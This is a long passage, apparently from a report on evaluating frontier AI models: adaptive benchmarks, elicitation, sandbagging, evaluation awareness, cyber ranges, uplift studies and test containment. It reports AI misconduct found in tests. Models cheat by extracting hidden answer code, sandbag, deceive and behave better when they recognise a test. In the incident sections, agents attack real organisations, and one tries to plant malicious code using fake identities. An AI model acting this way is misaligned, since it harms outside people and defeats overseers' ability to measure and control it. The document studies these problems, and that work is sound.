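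The questions therefore adapt to a panel of other models, and every model under test gets the same final set. A model's safety score is the share of prompts it refuses or otherwise answers safely. Five well-known models scored at least 93% on the static leaderboard but below 70% on the new prompts. The first two columns of figures below show these scores. The last two come from a separate check in which Deniz and colleagues had their main judge and a second judge, LlamaGuard 4, mark the same responses.

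| Model | Static leaderboard | New prompts, main result | New prompts, main judge in the check | New prompts, LlamaGuard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | 42.0% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% | 46.4% | 90.2% |
| Grok 4 | 97.0% | 68.6% | 74.7% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% | 26.3% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% | 52.4% | 94.5% |

The versions of Grok 4 and Gemini 3 were their companies' smaller, faster ones. All five models ranked in the top 12 of 14 on the static leaderboard and in the bottom five on the new prompts.

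The generator and the judge may have caused this change, and the models may be no less safe than the leaderboard suggested. As *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) explains, the number of failures can change because the detector is different or because the tests being produced have shifted. Deniz and colleagues ran several checks that help separate these explanations.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. With LlamaGuard 4 as the judge, all five models scored between 86% and 96%, not far below their results on the static leaderboard. LlamaGuard 4 is probably too lenient, because it has no category for some of the harms in the test, such as manipulation, and tends to mark those responses as safe. Two human annotators labelled 200 of the prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline and agreed on 93.5% of them, but they didn't label the responses, so this doesn't settle which judge was more accurate.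 Even under the main judge, the two sets of results differ by as much as 26 points for these models, and Grok 4 is above 70% in one of them. The claim that five models refused fewer than 70% of harmful requests is therefore not reliable.

Their order is much more reliable, because the two judges agreed closely on the ranking of the 20 models in the check. Under LlamaGuard 4, the five models were still among the lowest six, so a different judge would not have made them look like the safest models.

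The generator, the model that writes the prompts, is harder to rule out as an influence on the ranking. The ranking hardly changed when three stronger models replaced the three small ones on the panel, or when the prompts were generated again from scratch. But the robustness checks all used the same generator, so they can't show whether its style suits some targets better than others. It was possible to handle the prompts safely, since GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 scored 97% and 99% on them.

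The program also selected prompts partly for their difficulty, which lowers the scores by design. It measured difficulty using older models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which might have disadvantaged newer models from those families. Llama 3.3 came last, but Qwen 3.5 27B scored 99.1%, so this does not explain the overall pattern.

Much of the change in rank came from the mix of tests in the static leaderboard. Deniz and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Between the static and new safety rankings, τ was −0.016. The static score averaged seven tests of whether a model refused harmful requests and two of whether its output contained harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, so about five in six pairs of models were in the same order in both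 rankings.

The objection is therefore partly right. The judge determined how far the scores fell, and the leaderboard's mixture of tests accounted for much of the disagreement in rank. The results don't measure the models' capabilities, but they are still good evidence that these five have weaker safeguards against harmful requests than several others. That difference is hard to see when nearly every model scores above 93%.

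### Why a search does not give a rate

A search deliberately spends its time where failures are likely. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of situations of a certain kind and never in any others, and that one in 1,000 real conversations is of that kind. In real use, it misbehaves in

0.001 × 0.40 = 0.04% of conversations.

An auditor that has learned to create such situations in 80% of its conversations will find misbehaviour in 32% of all its conversations. This figure is 800 times the other, though both are correct. An auditor that never creates them will report zero, which is also correct for the conversations it held. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows how common a behaviour really is in the models they test.

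| Claim | Adaptive questions from a calibrated bank | Search by a tester and judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this, or sometimes does this | Supported for the tasks it passes | Supported by one confirmed case |
| The model's ability is below a given level | Supported if the bank has calibrated questions above that level | Weakly supported by a failed search, depending on how good the tester is |
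| The model does this in a given share of real use | Not supported | Not supported without a sample of real situations |

To estimate a rate, evaluators first have to define the group it covers, such as conversations with paying customers or coding tasks inside the company. Then they need a random sample from that group and a fixed way of scoring it. A search can help by showing them what to look for. Anthropic's researchers suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is, though Bloom's figure applies only to the scenarios Bloom generates.

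How often a model gives dangerous help in ordinary use may not be the right measure of catastrophic risk, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon will search for situations in which the model gives it and can keep trying after a hundred failures.

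## Finding the most the model can do

A persistent attacker will give the model better tools and more time than a hurried tester does, so even a fresh test at the right level of difficulty can understate what the model can do. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, more computing power and further training.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects cases where developers had apparently done too little to find the most their models could do. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. That is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not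 directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman picked the cases because they were bad, so they show how large the gap between testers can be but not its usual size.

### Refusals and prompts

Testers start by removing refusals, using a version of the model without refusal training if the developer's policy allows. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it received both the final model and a "railfree" version.

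This step is finished when the model attempts every task, but testers should check that the attempts are real. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model out of explicit refusals might leave it underperforming in less obvious ways. Comparing the model before and after this training on harmless tasks of the same kind would at least show whether the training had damaged it.

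A version that doesn't refuse requests is suitable for measuring a model's skill but not its conduct. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, ran tests designed to provoke deception in GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the thinking model took deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, and a version without refusals, called "helpful-only", did so in 28%.

Next, testers improve the prompts. They show the model solved examples, explain the answer format and tell it not to give up early. This recovers points lost to misunderstandings, but the results are noisy. Taylor and colleagues tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and found that apparently irrelevant text could raise a model's score as much as sensible instructions did. Different models also responded to different prompts, so testers can't simply reuse the best prompt from the last model. They should use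 practice tasks to choose prompts and stop when new prompts no longer raise the score on those tasks.

### Tools and scaffolds

A model may be capable of a task but fail because it lacks a tool it needs or loses track of its work halfway through. Testers can find such problems by reading failed attempts, then fix them in the scaffold.

A developer's own scaffold does not always get the best results from its model. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's own scaffold and older task set, and estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. With Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI sells, the estimate was below an hour. A simple scaffold that summarised earlier work when the model's memory filled up also seemed to do worse than METR's. The comparison was preliminary, and METR did not run the three scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

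METR also read many of the failures and found seven problematic tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. That figure is probably too high, because METR looked for faults only in the tasks the model had failed. Testers can move on once the remaining failures look like real mistakes and a well-made alternative scaffold does no better.

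### More attempts and more computing

A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic once planned to count such a task as passed, reasoning that a 10% success rate is probably easy to raise. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

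Testers can also let each attempt run for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those runs it received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was right. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the scaffold replaced old work with summaries when the record grew too long.

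| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

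The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised their success rate by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. The higher figure is more relevant to hackers, who can usually see whether an attack worked and try again. The lower figure is more relevant to someone making a pathogen, who gets no such quick signal. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to a user without feedback, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, and such a user would not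 know which answer to trust.

The gap is largest in hacking. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average. AISI later estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on these tasks from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

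A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as the human completion time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. In August 2025, the security company Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 only 50 turns at each hacking challenge. The model solved none of the four hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. By March 2026, the security company Irregular was allowing 1,000 turns in its tests. Models from before November 2025 gained less from larger budgets than later models did, so the conclusion about GPT-5 may have been right, but its failures within 50 turns were weak evidence for it.

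To decide when to stop, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast the success rate y was still rising at the largest budget, B:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

They treated the curve as level if g was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. AISI's hacking suite has 71 tasks with five runs each, so a single success is worth 0.28 points, and two extra successes in the last doubling are enough for a model to count as still improving. All ten models tested on the suite were still improving by this standard at 50 million tokens, so their scores are only lower bounds.

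Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success instead, which falls as the budget grows and then rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that fail anyway. This helps estimate what an attack would cost, but a tester who relies on it can stop searching too early. Suppose 100 attempts at $2 each produce 10 successes, or $20 per success, and 100 longer attempts at $10 each produce 40, or $25 per success. A tester who stopped at $2 per attempt would miss three quarters of the successes found with the larger budget.

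Pushing a model harder can also produce more cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability.

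### Training on similar tasks

The last step is to train the model on tasks like those in the test. A little training can bring out an ability that the model doesn't use by default, while a lot of training can teach it a new one. Testers concerned about misuse may want to count both kinds of ability if an attacker could also retrain the model.

The practice tasks must differ from the scored ones. Taylor and colleagues trained several models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most then won nearly every game. The opponent always made the same moves, so the models only had to repeat the demonstration. Testers can stop training when further examples no longer raise the score on tasks the model hasn't trained on.

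METR did not use this step to rule out dangerous abilities in GPT-5. It expected that models closer to concerning levels would need it.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is hard to detect. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that testers would have to compare the score with the model's true capability, which they may not know. Researchers therefore hide a known ability in a model and see whether they can recover it.

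*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an early way to test whether elicitation can recover abilities a model hides. The researchers trained a model to copy a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a weak model's answers otherwise. They included many wrong passwords in training so that only the right one would unlock the ability. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever attempts score well, largely recovered the locked ability without the password.

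In a later, harder test by Taylor and colleagues, a red team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and a blue team tried to identify those two. The blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, changing prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It classified only one model correctly and wrongly concluded that all three honest models were hiding an ability. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

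Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct demonstration, one sandbagging model did better than it had with its password. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagging model, but an analysis after the game showed that training would have raised its score on a hacking test by about 35 points, compared with 13 for the password. Some honest models also improved by ten points, so the blue team couldn't tell them from the sandbagging ones. Testers who want to know the most a model can do don't need to tell them apart, because they can use the higher score whatever caused it.

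However, the demonstration had to come from the right task. Training on other tasks didn't help with a model that sandbagged selectively, and training against refusals didn't help with either sandbagging model. Jang and colleagues then built models that kept an ability hidden even through reinforcement learning, though fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered it.

Recovering a planted ability is weak evidence that testers could recover one that a model hid for its own reasons. The researchers used training to hide the ability, so further training may undo the hiding unusually easily. They also had the password, so they knew how much there was to find. Taylor and colleagues used demonstrations from a Claude model stronger than the Llama models under test, but there may be no stronger model to demonstrate tasks for a new frontier model. The samples are also small. A method that worked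 only 22% of the time would still recover two abilities out of two in one experiment in 20.

Sandbagging that researchers train into a model may be harder to detect from its written reasoning than sandbagging the model chooses itself. A model trained to underperform doesn't need to reason about it, while one that decides to underperform may write down its plan. METR had an automatic monitor check GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a newer monitor checked 51 transcripts and flagged seven, all false alarms. This monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If it did equally well on real ones, up to about 7% of runs could still contain such reasoning. Probes don't depend on written reasoning, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that they vary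 from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

Testers can also give a model the same tasks with and without a note saying they are part of a dangerous-capability test, as *Propensities Please* does. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging, even if nobody knows the model's full ability. But a model that recognises the test without the note could underperform both times.

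### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Frontier models do much better than chance at this, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that their answers don't show whether a model recognised a test while taking it. Testers can instead count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but this misses any recognition the model doesn't write down.

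A probe can look for evaluation awareness that a model does not express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, the best probe scored a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it.

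Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their models, but they measure it differently, so their rates are not comparable. In 2025, METR saw GPT-5 name the exact task it was doing in one run and misidentify the test in others. In 2026, METR reported "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

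Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less in a test of skill than in a test of conduct, because the model still has to do the work. A pass is good evidence of ability unless the model can find the answer key, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. A failure is misleading only if the model also deliberately underperforms, and training may undo that. In a test of conduct, a model can pass by behaving well whenever it thinks it is being watched. Testers can't check for this by training the model to misbehave, because the training could create the behaviour they are trying to measure.

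Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10% of other situations. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of all tests.

Researchers disagree about whether real models behave like this. Apollo found that GPT-5 showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that recognising a test made it behave better. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed remarks in a model's reasoning about being tested, and this changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) did the same to open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects.

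Testers can try to make a test look more like real use, or intervene in the model. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could confirm that this worked only because they had planted the behaviour themselves. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it can have side effects. When Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted test awareness in several models, safety-relevant behaviour shifted by different amounts and in different directions. If a model behaves worse after such a change, testers may not know whether they have revealed its usual behaviour or altered it.

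A developer could also train a model to stop mentioning tests, but the model might still recognise them. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, and it credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to evade detection.

### The assurance checklist

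Outside testers can't see how a developer trained a model, so they can't rule out every way a result might be misleading. For GPT-5, METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI about them.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI answered |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the tests | It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
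| The model was not far better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotaging research | METR's results fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor |
| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's results | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |

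These answers cover things that prompting the model could not reveal. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But METR had to take OpenAI's word for them. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which it used a longer version of the checklist, METR stated that it had "not independently verified" the answers.

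An honest developer can also be wrong. During the two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. OpenAI can only report problems it has noticed, so "no known evidence" of a problem means little if nobody has looked for one.

In 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published account. METR said the staff had not changed its conclusions, but it advised the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also thought a traditional pre-release test could not show whether a model was simply getting better at evading its developer's monitoring, because testing for this would require deep access to internal systems.

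Earlier that year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of testing one model just before its release. METR said that greater access let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It considers regular assessments of whole companies much more promising than pre-release tests for judging misalignment.

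## Testing in realistic settings without causing harm

Careful elicitation can bring out a model's best score on a test, but that score may have little to do with real harm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on separate network-attack challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. The UK's AISI later had both models attack a complete simulated company network. Although their earlier scores differed by only six points, Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol never succeeded.

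Evaluators have two main ways to get closer to real conditions. They can build a simulated environment for the model to attack, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

### What biology quizzes leave out

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biology tests of eight AI companies. Quizzes that a program can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no evidence that they tested for biological risk.

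Some quizzes are further from real work than others. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error that was added to a published laboratory protocol. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a high score means. Ho and Berg put more weight on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether a model can give practical troubleshooting advice that is hard to find online. Claude Mythos 5.1 has since scored far above the experts who took it.

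Ho and Berg regard a low score on these quizzes as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as highly ambiguous. Sceptics point to two obstacles that a text quiz can't measure. People learn the necessary manual skills only by doing experiments, and a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. RAND found that some hard biology questions still distinguish between new models, but that doesn't resolve either objection.

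Still, neither objection shows that a high-scoring model is harmless. Virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could help amateurs make a weapon, but couldn't rule it out. For that reason, they thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

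### Zero Energy

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack. AISI's staff built a weak path into its earlier ranges for the model to find. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A newer version of that model succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three, and broke into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

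AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and use an attack path on their own in a network whose security has been reviewed by experts. The work took five months. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

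*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no account on it. It must gain administrative control of the research part, and AISI tells it nothing beyond that goal.

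| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*). The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

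Twelve successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed in at least 78% of attacks on this network (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). But to estimate how often the model would break into hardened company networks in general, AISI would need many different networks, and this one took five months. The models' methods do suggest that their skill would carry over. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

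Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one:

- No person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A setup error in the router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.
- AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that worked badly inside the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

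AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Neglected systems often give attackers an easy way in, so leaving them out may have made the range harder in that respect. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could also improve the models' results.

The test therefore does not show that $168 buys a break-in at a well-defended company, because a security team would have had 15 hours to notice the typical attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in hacking tests for this reason, and because passive targets may soon be too easy for the best models. Even so, the result is much stronger evidence of danger than a quiz score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models found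 attack paths nobody had deliberately placed, and AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

A model's failure on a cyber range is stronger evidence that it lacks a capability when the range is easier than a real network. GPT-5.6 Sol could not take over the network even with extra access and no defenders, so it would probably also have failed if the network had been defended. This helps to rule out that Sol can break into hardened systems. It doesn't show that Sol is harmless to weaker ones, since the earlier GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

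Elicitation affects the results of realistic tests as much as those of quizzes. Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That may have been true of Irregular's targets and test conditions, but it was not a general limit. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap surrounding software then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models.

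### Uplift studies

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack inside a simulation, but it can't make a pathogen without someone to do the laboratory work. The question in biology is how much the model helps that person. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing three conditions:

1. People work without the model but with web search and other ordinary tools.
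2. The model works alone.
3. People work with the model.

The first group is the control. Without it, testers can't tell whether participants succeeded because of the model or would have found the answer online anyway. Testers assign people to the two human groups at random, so that skill and motivation differ only by chance. They also define success in advance, because otherwise they could choose whichever outcome made the model look safest. The model-only condition shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

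Participants do a harmless proxy task, as in the safety case for hacking. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether results on the proxy task predict results on similar tasks. In their example, a prediction is adequate if it explains more than 25% of the variation, which could leave almost three quarters unexplained.

The usual measure is the uplift ratio:

U = average result with the model / average result without it.

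Anthropic ran a study for Claude Opus 4 in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The baseline score for participants with only the internet was 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement. Ho and Berg point out that this would require a score of 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, a perfect plan would have been only a fourfold improvement, so no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the maximum was 100%. The study was also text-based, so it didn't test manual skill.

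The ratio is misleading at the other extreme too. If nobody in the control group succeeds, any success with the model makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, but if one person in 20 succeeds with the model and none in 20 without it, the difference could easily be luck. Testers should report both success rates and their margins of error alongside the ratio.

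### Why uplift studies miss release dates

Dangerous tasks are hard, so few participants succeed, and testers need many of them to detect a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, each group needs roughly

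n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.645 gives the 95% chance of detection. If 5% succeed without the model and 25% with it, testers need 77 people in each group. To detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, they need about 715.

Suppose each of the 154 people in the smaller study needs four weeks in a laboratory with room for 20. The experiments alone would take 32 weeks, not counting the time needed to recruit participants, approve the protocol and analyse the results. By then, the company would probably have released a newer model.

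A small study can save time, but it may find no significant difference even if the model helps a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want evidence that any effect is below a level set in advance, which usually takes more participants. Ho and Berg warn that short studies may also underestimate uplift because a real attacker could work for longer and be more determined.

Ho and Berg suggest running the most thorough studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of before each release. Vaccaro and colleagues would use past studies to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and run another study if the predicted uplift is too high. This would be fast, but it relies on benchmarks, many of which are saturated, and the past relationship may not hold if a new model is suddenly much more capable.

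### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they did this autonomously. OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, was not involved. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and entered another organisation's live network. To escape such a test, a model needs the same skills that the test is meant to measure.

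In the same month, a test at AISI harmed nobody only because people outside the institute were careful. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. Its staff had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access on, since real attackers have it and the models needed to download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

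In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The agents used the internet connection they had and did not break out of the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which they ran.

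Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. This rate isn't an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Errors in the instructions had led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

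Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test more dangerous as well as less accurate, since a model may treat real people as part of the exercise.

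### What containment requires

Järviniemi and colleagues' results show why evaluators can't rely on a model's own judgement to keep it within bounds. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening its controls on internet access, reviewing how it designs tests, and adding monitoring meant to flag or block actions outside the permitted scope as they happen.

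Evaluators also have to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It had overlooked another set of transcripts and did not find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. Trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each run would probably have revealed the mistake much sooner.

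Each of these protections takes away something that an attacker would have.

| Protection | What the test loses |
|---|---|
| Blocking the internet or allowing only approved sites | The model can't look up a recently published flaw or download a tool that testers didn't expect it to need |
| Replacing people with simulated ones | The test can't show whether a deception would work on a real person |
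| Stopping a run when the model goes out of bounds | Nobody learns whether the attack would have succeeded |
| Using an artificial network | The model may miss opportunities that real users and old systems would create |

Most of these losses can make a model look weaker than it is. Testers can recover some realism by copying useful tools and documents into the sealed environment. They should also read failed runs to see whether a blocked request or a monitor caused the failure.

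Realistic targets are expensive to create safely. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would save money but put other people's systems at risk.

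AISI used its own software as a safer target. It spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a staging version of its research platform, a copy used for trying out changes. The models found several real problems, including one that could have let an attacker impersonate other users, and AISI fixed them. This let the models examine a real system with its owner's permission. But the exercise tested how well they could find weaknesses, not whether they could carry out a full attack, and AISI can't use the problems it fixed to test the next model.

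## Making a changing test repeatable and statistically sound

A test that changes for every model is hard for others to check. A second evaluator can't repeat it question by question, because the first has retired the questions or chosen them in response to the model's answers. If the two get different results, they may not be able to tell whether the model, the questions or the testers caused the difference.

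### Repeating the procedure

Polling companies interview different people every month, but their results are comparable because they choose people the same way each time. Evaluators can similarly fix and publish their procedure, then repeat it.

| Part of the procedure | Example of what to publish |
|---|---|
| Task source | 300 tasks, drawn at random from a private bank of 2,000 |
| Tester's budget | Three people with hacking experience, 40 hours each, and 50 million tokens per attempt |
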